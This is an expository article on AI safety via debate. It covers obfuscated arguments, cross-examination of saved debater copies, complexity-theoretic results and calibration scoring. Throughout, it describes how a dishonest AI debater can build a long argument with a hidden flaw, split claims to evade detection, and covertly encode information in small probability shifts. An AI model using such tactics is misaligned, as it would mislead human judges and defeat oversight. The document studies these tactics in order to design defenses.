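# Burden-shifting and other remedies for obfuscated arguments in AI debate

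## What is an obfuscated argument, and what must a remedy achieve?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Developers then train the model on the verdicts. If honest argument wins more often than dishonest argument, the model should learn to give true answers, even to questions that the judge could not settle alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal, and its central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

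An obfuscated argument supports a false answer through many steps, nearly all of them correct, and neither debater can find the wrong one. Researchers encountered such arguments in experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020, and much of the later theory of debate is an attempt to overcome them.

### The rules of a recursive debate

In the simplest form of debate the two systems take turns making short statements and the judge reads them all. Either may argue for any answer, including the one its opponent has chosen. To test the method, experimenters assign the sides: an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describe what happened when people played these parts in free text. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to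 understand them and steered the exchange away from the weak part of the case. The team therefore wrote rules that narrow a debate to one point at a time:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other objects to it. Each supports their side with an argument of two to four sub-claims.
2. Each debater lists objections to the opponent's argument. An objection may target one sub-claim, or the inference from the sub-claims to the conclusion.
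3. The debater under attack concedes or challenges each objection.
4. The debate starts again with one of the challenged objections as its only subject. This is the recursion. (The team had not settled who should choose the objection, and to be on the safe side they let the dishonest debater do it.)
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate has reached its maximum depth, the judge decides who is right about the last small claim. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

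Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater says there are eight. The claim of nine depends on there being five primes up to 10, so the honest debater objects to that, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. It depends in turn on there being two primes from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds only one prime, 7, and rules against the claim of nine without listing the primes up to 20.

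An argument tree consists of a claim, the sub-claims that support it, the sub-claims that support those, and so on down to leaves simple enough to judge. The judge sees only one path through the tree. Elizabeth Barnes explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP in April 2021 why one path should be enough. One debater has a tree in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent's search ends on a sound leaf, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree.

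Barnes added that a transcript convinces only a reader who assumes that the unchallenged answers were correct. The 2019 rules rest on the same assumption, because they count an argument as correct when the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. This puts the burden of proof on the objector, so the outcome depends on whether the objector can find a flaw.

### What debate promised in theory

In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would let a judge settle questions whose full argument nobody could read. They give a larger version of the prime-counting debate, in which the question is how many primes there are up to 2^n. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half he thinks is wrong. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after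 about n rounds they are arguing about a single number. For n = 100, the range holds about 10^30 numbers, but the judge does only about a hundred additions and tests one number for primality.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the hope precise. It mainly distinguishes quantities that grow polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube) from quantities that grow exponentially, for example by roughly doubling with each added symbol. Four classes of yes-or-no questions matter for debate.

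| Class | Which questions belong to it | What it corresponds to in debate |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check | One system gives an argument and the judge checks it |
| MA | As in NP, but the fast checker may use random choices and has a small chance of error | Debaters with limited computing power |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can find the answer with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time | The 2018 game, with unlimited debaters |
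| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, and so may the checking | The game with an added rule, cross-examination, and unlimited debaters |

The argument for PSPACE replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes a single statement x, she can win exactly when some x exists with H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may answer with y, Alice needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. With polynomially many turns, the condition becomes "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ...", and by a standard theorem every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form. PSPACE includes perfect play in any game of limited length. It also includes simulating a physical process over exponentially many steps, if the process's state at any moment has a short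 description.

The theorem assumes optimal play, which may require enormous computation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps. They let the debaters have arbitrary computing power and called the result an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes the same assumption as an honest strategy that can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Researchers expected that a trained model might have clever internal representations of a problem and could unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. They didn't expect to build debaters with unlimited computing power.

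### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A problem then called the long computation problem appeared in the 2019 experiments. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it must if there is no friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not identify the mistake.

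In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the general phenomenon and gave it its present name. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three further things hold:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that going through it in any naive way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

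They also require that the honest debater be unable to persuade the judge that, if the argument had a flaw, an opponent should be able to show it. It also matters that the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, because a debater who knew could be made to reveal it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any known method. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly distinguishes primes from composite numbers without finding factors, and finds that the number is composite. To defend the test, the honest debater offers a two-step proof. The first step claims that a certain lemma is true, and the second that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

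The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors because it has none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, because the dishonest debater has chosen X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim to attack could factor the number by repeating this with other values of X. Without that ability, the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again, and the debate ends at a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor, as the dishonest debater claims.

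The dishonest debater can treat the primality proof in the same way, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong because there are no factors, but that the proof is long and the wrong step is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano use this case to show the structure of the problem. They do not think it would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

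The structure does not need a famous hard problem. To defend a false statement F, a debater can pick any statement A that neither side can decide and that seems as likely true as false, then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends "A" with another undecided statement B, by claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Together these imply A. If A is true, both hold; if A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. The debater defends "if A, then F" the same way with a further statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds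 one claim in 1,024 is false.

The recipe for an obfuscated argument is less precise in ordinary language. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must substantially help the argument if it is false and the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough substantial falsehoods to support almost anything.

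### The physics debates

Whether people can do this outside logic and cryptography is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran with human debaters. They picked judges who did well on a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question. The problems were short and deceptive, about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track, or a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build a dishonest argument that looked no different from an honest one for every physics question they were studying. In the trees they published, the early branch points don't show which half contains the error, and they saw no easy way to find it without inspecting every node.

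Length alone doesn't identify an obfuscated argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Two of the honest trees already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded, and a third had more than 20 nodes when only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The trees were also largely conjunctive, meaning that the conclusion depended on many steps all being correct. In the leaves of the two larger trees, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

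Honest arguments grow this long because an expert's reasons for a belief seldom take the form of an argument that a layperson can follow. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may recognise at once that an energy argument suits a new one. In the debate, the physicist has to either justify that instinct or argue without it, and both make the argument tree larger than the physicist's original reasoning.

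Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the natural emergence of obfuscation in these experiments as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it. Barnes was more guarded. She told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had constructed a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that one could get good at making them with practice, but they had not systematically tried the arguments on other experts, who might have found the flaws. The physics trees therefore show that honest arguments can be long and fragile, as one can see by reading them. The claim that a dishonest debater can reliably produce an undetectable error in any field is a plausible extrapolation, and the logical construction shows that nothing in principle prevents it.

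### Two tests for a remedy

Suppose two debaters disagree about a complicated argument. One claims that a flaw is unlikely enough for the argument to be trustworthy, and the other claims that there is very probably a flaw somewhere but cannot say where. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

Take an argument with 1,000 leaves, one of them false, and a debate that ends at a single leaf. Since the honest debater has to guess, 999 debates in 1,000 end with the judge looking at a true statement, exactly as they would if the whole argument were true. For an even chance of meeting the false leaf the judge would have to read 500 of them. Barnes and Christiano remark that with the resources to check that many steps one could drop the debate, have both sides write out their proofs in full and run an automatic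 checker over them. (For debaters with limited computing power, they conclude, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.)

A misleading argument is much easier to expose when its conclusion can survive some errors, because a single hidden flaw is then not enough to make the conclusion wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it. If a debater says that two thirds of them do, the claim can be false only if the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, and checking a few at random will soon expose that.

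Simply changing the burden of proof does not help with large conjunctive arguments. If an argument stands until the opponent exhibits a flaw, the obfuscated argument wins 999 times in 1,000. If an argument falls whenever the opponent claims that it must contain a flaw somewhere, the obfuscated argument loses, but so does every true argument of the same size, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim. The judge has the same evidence about the obfuscated argument and the true one, and so must give both the same verdict. A remedy must either give the judge a way to distinguish them or accept one of the two errors.

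Complexity theorists have names for the two things one would like. Li and colleagues define them for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, then whatever Alice does, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by playing honestly.
- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, then whatever Bob does, Alice can always win by breaking it down honestly and correctly.

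Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A judge can be perfectly sound by always ruling for Bob, or perfectly complete by always ruling for Alice. The original game achieved both in theory, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. To deal with obfuscated arguments, a remedy must also let the honest side win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

If soundness fails, training rewards a model for convincing people of falsehoods, whereas if completeness fails, a true answer goes unrewarded and the people relying on debate have to manage without it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this distinction for a protocol that works only when small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not upset the conclusion. On other questions the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.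 Barnes and Christiano thought missing answers would matter a good deal, because they believed many important decisions have no justification small enough or robust enough to check. A remedy that preserves soundness can therefore still be a poor one, depending on which true answers it gives up.

The best-known remedy is prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator only assigns them probabilities. The prover must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction, so the estimator wins when neither debater can locate a flaw. The discussion below covers the other remedies, beginning with the rule that lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent.

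## Does cross-examination reveal a flaw the dishonest debater cannot find?

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to their rules in 2019 to deal with ambiguous language. Breaking a debate into small claims had made ambiguity harder to avoid, because a debater had only 250 characters for an argument and the judge saw it with little context. A dishonest debater could make a claim X that had two reasonable meanings. One meaning was true but did not support the conclusion, and the other supported the conclusion but was false. The dishonest debater defended the true meaning when the honest debater attacked X, then switched to the false one when the honest debater attacked the step from X to the conclusion. The judge could not rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters with so little space are ambiguous too.

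Barnes first considered making the debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because a hostile questioner can take the argument in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that does not know what happened later in the debate.

### Questioning a saved copy

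Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system running the debate saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later send the copy a question and get an answer, each up to 200 characters long. The copy has no information about which branch the debate has taken since. The questioner may ask about ten times, then choose one answer and quote it to the judge in place of an argument. This is easy to arrange with a language model because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out, one can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input. As a substitute, human debaters went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate from there if an answer surprised the questioner.

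Barnes and colleagues discuss an example from their physics debates in which an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that the tub will overflow once the air escapes, because the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement goes up. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the submerged volume of the ice and air together, or of the ice alone. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the combined submerged volume stays the same when the bubble escapes. The submerged volume of the ice does increase, but this does not make the tub overflow.

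The honest debater asks the saved copy which of the two it meant. There are three possible results:

- **The ice alone.** The displacement does increase, so the honest debater attacks the inference from there to the water spilling over.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the exchange to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues only say that they hope this works.

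The copy can't choose the more convenient meaning because it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. If it answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two contradictory answers. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater knows which claim is false under that meaning and attacks it.

### Why this raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP

In the 2018 game, a debater who claims a result for a long computation gives its state at the midpoint, and the opponent attacks the half that contains the error. This works only if the midpoint state is short enough for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2^n steps whose states are longer than the whole debate transcript, so the dishonest debater can describe them only vaguely. After two moves, exponentially many precise states may fit the description of the midpoint. Some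 are compatible with the description of the earlier state and others with that of the later one, but none is compatible with both. The honest debater cannot learn which half to attack by asking any reasonable number of questions.

A saved copy of the dishonest debater makes its vague description precise, one bit at a time. Suppose that a copy from the start of the debate, when asked for bit i of state k, would give one answer more than half the time. Those majority answers define a complete list of states, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, although nobody writes the list down. Since the claimed result is false, at least one step in the list breaks the rules of the computation. The honest debater steers the debate to that step, say from Sⱼ to Sⱼ₊₁, where the judge needs to see only the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater states those bits as they are in the list, the judge sees an illegal step.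 If it changes a bit to make the step legal, the honest debater asks the original copy for that bit several times and shows the judge that the majority answer contradicts the new one.

The same method can hold a debater to an exponentially long proof, so cross-examination extends debate to NEXP. The opponent can look up any line of the proof by asking a copy of the debater that doesn't know which other lines are in dispute.

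The result depends on two strong assumptions. One is unlimited computing power, which the honest debater needs to find a broken step in an exponentially long list. The other is that the honest debater knows what the saved copy would answer, even to questions that nobody asks. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making both debaters copies of one model, and Barnes told Filan that they would also share activations, the intermediate results of the network's calculations. A reader of the write-up objected that two copies of a model might each focus on their own side, as two copies of a person would if they were racing to solve different puzzles. The reply was that both debaters could be outputs of a single network, and that a much larger uncertainty was whether anything in this direction would work at all.

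*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes the need for unlimited computing power by limiting the questions. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, each debater does work roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. A later version of the protocol allows for human judges who don't always agree. As an example, the paper describes a model that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and lists its reasons for including or excluding each study. A second model points to a decision that looks wrong, and human raters consider only that decision.

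*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of exchange "cross-examination" and calculates how little the judge has to read. For a computation of 2^20 (about a million) elementary operations, the judge can settle a dispute over the result by reading 23 bits. The paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so this figure measures the judge's effort but leaves out the effort of finding the mistake, which is the hard part with an obfuscated argument.

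### Consistent answers with nothing to hide

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater was hiding which meaning it had in mind. Once the honest debater knew that, it could easily find the false claim. The author of an obfuscated argument has no such fact to hide. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X can mean both statements literally. A saved copy of the debater will repeat them every time, whichever range of numbers the debate has moved to. These consistent answers prevent the debater from moving the flaw, but the honest debater still can't tell which of the two statements is false.

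The dishonest debater must lie about whether it believes its own conclusion. But that lie is the same in every branch of the debate, so a copy can tell it without knowing which branch it is in. If the opponent asks the copy where the mistake is, it can truthfully answer that it doesn't know of a mistake in any particular step.

Barnes and colleagues give a numerical case in which the dishonest debater states everything openly. Two debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short interval have some property, but for most longer intervals they can only estimate the count, with some random error. For one long interval, both happen to know the true count. The dishonest debater claims a count that is 8 too high. It estimates the count for each half of the interval, then adds half of the shortfall from its claimed total to each estimate. Each half is now about 4 too high on average, which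 the honest debater cannot distinguish from ordinary estimation error. After ten rounds of halving, about 8 errors are scattered over 1,024 short intervals. The honest debater has had to guess at each round, so the debate will probably end at an interval where the claimed count is correct. Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because the debater has already stated its numbers and can calculate any others by a rule that the copy would also follow.

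The Bernoulli debate, in which Barnes argued both sides of a question about water jets, shows the same failure in ordinary physics. She believed that a correct argument for unequal jets would have to involve some energy loss, and that Bernoulli's principle applies when there is none, so she had good reason to distrust the dishonest argument. Yet she believed each of its steps. Because Barnes was her own opponent, she knew how the other side would answer any question. The debate therefore fully met one of the two assumptions behind the NEXP result, but it still failed because she didn't know enough physics to find the mistake. She could have answered questions about each step sincerely and consistently, and a copy of her would have lacked the same knowledge. This was one person and one question, and another physicist might have spotted the error.

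Barnes and colleagues considered whether the honest side could win anyway, since the argument from perpetual motion is simpler and more compelling. They did not want to rely on this because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They wanted the judge to decide each debate on one very small claim, which they thought was more likely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

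### Asking how the debater came to its belief

Another approach is to question debaters about their reasoning instead of their claims. Someone who constructs an obfuscated argument usually starts from the answer and works backwards, so the argument is not the basis for the debater's own beliefs. Barnes and Christiano considered identifying obfuscated arguments this way but concluded that it would not work, because honest debaters also give arguments that differ from the reasoning that led them to their conclusions, as when a physicist has to justify an intuition to a layperson.

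Suppose the judge ruled against any debater whose argument differed from its actual reasoning. A dishonest debater would claim that it had reasoned exactly as it argued, which is one more lie it can tell consistently. An honest debater that admitted a difference would lose.

The truthful answer may also be impossible to check. Barnes told Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could report how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But a model that learns efficiently will not have kept those records.

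### Questioning language models

Experiments with language models have tested parts of this procedure. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for contradictions in a model's explanation of its answer. The system extracts simple statements from the question and the explanation, then turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer a consistent model would give. In one example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. The model says the guest with the flyers is the one who is giving, so the system asks whether donating items is giving. To be consistent, the model would have to say no.

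Villa and colleagues tried the system on 20 starting questions with an older model, Flan-UL2, and had human annotators rate the follow-up questions. With the best version, 45 per cent of the follow-ups got full marks from at least two annotators, meaning that the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. A language model without the extraction step reached 38.3 per cent. In another 30 per cent of cases, the best version failed to produce a question or an expected answer. These figures measure the quality of the questions, not how often questioning exposes a false answer. Villa and colleagues also warn that an explanation can be consistent without reflecting what actually led to the answer.

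A model can also be consistently wrong without any intention to deceive. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked Qwen, Llama and Mistral models short questions about science and trivia. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 additional random samples. One standard method detects errors by measuring how much a model's answers vary between samples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones when tested with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer of the varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

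Like that detection method, putting the same question to several copies catches only answers that vary. Tan and colleagues studied sincere mistakes by 2024 models on short questions, not strategic ones in long arguments. Even so, their result supports the view that repeated questioning will miss a false step that a model asserts every time.

They also found that different models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. A debater from another model family might therefore catch mistakes that a copy would miss. But it would lack a copy's ability to predict the opponent's answers, which the original form of cross-examination depends on. It also would not help with a step that no available model can check.

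There is more evidence on live questioning, where a judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than in debates. When a human stood in for the model, many of the judges' errors arose because that person obscured the relevant evidence. Asking questions is therefore not enough to overcome obfuscation in its everyday sense. But the person answering had seen the whole conversation, so we can't infer from these results how well saved copies would work. None of these experiments tested questioning saved copies about an argument whose flaw neither side could find.

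### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues also worried about training, because cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, even though all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate in secret.

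If a team settles on rock, the other team can settle on paper, and the first team then does better with scissors. If teammates each choose at random to avoid being predictable, they make different moves two times out of three and lose. One team or the other can always do better by changing its strategy, so the game has no equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the same was true of debate with cross-examination, and that training might therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour.

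Honest copies can coordinate more easily because each can tell the truth. This works well for a question with a clear answer, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air, but is less reliable for obscure questions. One reader of the write-up proposed that a debater should lose outright if it and its saved copy gave different answers to a yes-or-no question, but noted that a dishonest debater could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest copies would probably disagree.

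### What cross-examination achieves, and what it costs

Cross-examination is still a good remedy for ambiguity and evasion. Barnes told Filan that it was the rule she was most pleased with, and that she thought rule changes had fixed ambiguity, whereas obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach. Her evidence was the team's own practice debates. A debater can use cross-examination to make an opponent take a position early. If the opponent won't say whether it accepts a claim but relies on that claim later, the judge can see the earlier refusal. Questioning also establishes claims that both sides accept, which the judge can take as true.

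Cross-examination controls only what a debater asserts, and a debater can still choose among many acceptable assertions. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed this mathematically for a protocol where debaters report probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. A debater can shift each report by too little for the judge to penalise, and use the pattern of shifts to convey information about another matter while still winning the debate. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for persistent deviations across several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

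In theory, cross-examination excludes no true answers, because the copies of an honest debater who means one thing and tells the truth will not contradict it. Cross-examination also expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. In practice, honest models can make random slips. Suppose one answers some question correctly nine times out of ten. An opponent who may ask ten times and quote the worst answer has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If any contradiction lost the debate, true answers that depend on vague concepts would often lose. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to rule against a debater on compelling evidence that it has lied or been misleading, so the judge can overlook a harmless slip. Cross-examination weakens neither true arguments with a great many steps nor obfuscated ones, because in both cases the debater can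 answer consistently about every step.

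## Do probabilities and calibration scoring expose a hidden flaw?

Cross-examination holds debaters to their answers, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have no suitable answer to give. Suppose it knows that one of 1,000 steps is false but not which one. If the rules require a yes or no on each step, it can accept them all, which concedes a false conclusion. It can reject one at random and be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Or it can reject them all and make 999 false statements. It would describe its knowledge much better by giving each step a 99.9 per cent probability of being true.

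In their 2020 rules, Barnes and Christiano let debaters give probabilities because debaters are often uncertain about facts or about reasoning they cannot complete. Each debater states a probability for the same sub-claim, and the judge's view of that sub-claim decides between them, so the rules need a way to compare the two probabilities.

### Why rewarding wins favours overconfidence

The obvious way to score debaters' probabilities is to give the win to whoever was closer to the judge's ruling. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98 per cent likely to be true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. The dishonest debater is closer whenever the claim turns out true, and so wins 98 times in 100. A model trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate.

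They therefore trained debaters to maximise an expected score instead, using the logarithmic scoring rule. A debater who gives a claim probability r scores ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. A debater who is certain scores zero, the best possible score, if right and loses an infinite amount if wrong.

If the claim's real probability is p, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This is highest when r = p, so the debater does best by stating its real probability, which is what makes the rule a proper scoring rule. When the honest debater says p and the dishonest one says q, the honest debater's expected advantage is

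p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

In the example, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 nats on each true claim and loses 5.3 nats on each false one. Over 100 claims it gains about 2 nats and loses about 10.6, so the honest debater scores higher by an average of 0.086 nats per claim.

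### A thousand steps and one flaw

Now take the argument with 1,000 steps. The honest debater says 99.9 per cent for each step and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. A debater who wants to present the whole argument as about 90 per cent safe has to be roughly that confident, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is 0.905. If the judge examines one step at random and never makes a mistake, the scores in nats are:

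| The step is | How often | Honest score | Dishonest score | Honest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 999 in 1,000 | −0.0010 | −0.0001 | −0.0009 |
| False | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −9.2 | +2.3 |

The average advantage is about 0.0014 nats per step examined, about sixty times smaller than in the 98 per cent example. It is still positive, so enough training with perfect verdicts would favour the honest debater. But over a series of such debates, the honest debater is slightly behind until the judge examines a false step, which has only an even chance of happening at least once in 693 debates. In any single debate, the dishonest debater is ahead 999 times in 1,000 on average. Scoring can therefore improve what a model learns over many debates, but it does very little to help the judge of any single debate.

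The dishonest debater can also avoid the penalty simply by giving the same 99.9 per cent. The two debaters then agree about every step and get the same score. They disagree only about whether the steps together support the conclusion, and scoring the steps separately doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### How precise the judge has to be

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps but always recognises a false one. Over the whole argument, this judge would reject about ten true steps and one false step.

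These errors favour the less confident debater, because every rejection hurts the more confident side. They raise the honest debater's average advantage from 0.0014 to 0.024 nats per step, but they help a dishonest objector almost as much. In a true argument of 1,000 steps, where an honest defender says 99.99 per cent for each step and a dishonest objector says 99.9 per cent, the objector gains 0.022 nats per step with the same judge. In principle one could tell the two arguments apart, because the judge rejects 1.1 per cent of steps in one and 1.0 per cent in the other. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 40,000 judgments and exact knowledge of the judge's error rate.

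The judge's errors also change what the debaters learn to say. A scoring rule rewards a debater for predicting the verdict, which is the same as predicting the truth only if the judge is always right. With this judge, a debater scores best by giving a probability of 99 per cent even to steps it knows to be true.

The physics debates of 2020 were already close to this limit, since the judge often needed at least 99 per cent confidence at a leaf to favour the honest side. In the largest disagreement in those argument trees, the honest debater says 99.99 per cent and the opponent says 96. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who uses their own confidence in the claim to calculate each debater's expected score will favour the honest debater only when that confidence is above 99.3 per cent. If one of the larger trees had 60 steps when complete and the judge was 99 per cent sure of each, the chance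 that all were right would be only 55 per cent, assuming independent errors.

Measurements suggest that real judges are far from such precision. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured people's calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, which is only a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one answer instead, the score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

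AI judges have similar trouble at high confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a language model for the probability that one answer was better than another in 490 pairs. In its most confident group of forecasts, the model gave an average probability of 88 per cent, but the favoured answer was better 76 per cent of the time. Probabilities read directly from the model's output were less accurate, averaging 98 per cent when the favoured answer was better 61 per cent of the time. A single small step should be easier to judge than the whole answers or debates in these tests, but the 1,000-step case depends on a difference of 0.09 percentage points.

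Averaging over many judgments removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, so a jury helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

### Conditioning on earlier answers

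Separate probabilities cannot express everything the honest debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater argues from two claims, A and B, and the honest debater has other evidence that the two cannot both be true. If the honest debater gives each claim a probability of 50 per cent, there seems to be a one-in-four chance that both are true.

Barnes and Christiano solved this by making each answer conditional on the earlier answers of the debater who wrote the question. The honest debater now says that A is 50 per cent likely, and that B is 0 per cent likely if A is true. Multiplying the two gives zero, the right probability for the whole argument. The rule also stops the dishonest debater from copying the honest one's numbers, because that would concede the conclusion.

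They report that their rules, including this one, do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. They don't calculate how much conditioning helps. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies their rule to the 1,000 steps.

The honest debater gives the first step a probability of 999/1,000. If that step is true, the flaw is among the remaining 999, so the second step gets 998/999. The probabilities fall until step 999 gets 1/2 and step 1,000 gets 0, because if all the earlier steps are true, the last one must be false. A dishonest debater who still gives the last step 99.99 per cent has made a very bad forecast.

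But the forecast for step 1,000 applies only if the first 999 steps are all true, which happens only when the flaw is in the last step. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the forecast cannot be scored. The judge can therefore almost never score the forecasts on which the debaters disagree most. Even a forecast for step 501 cannot be scored half the time.

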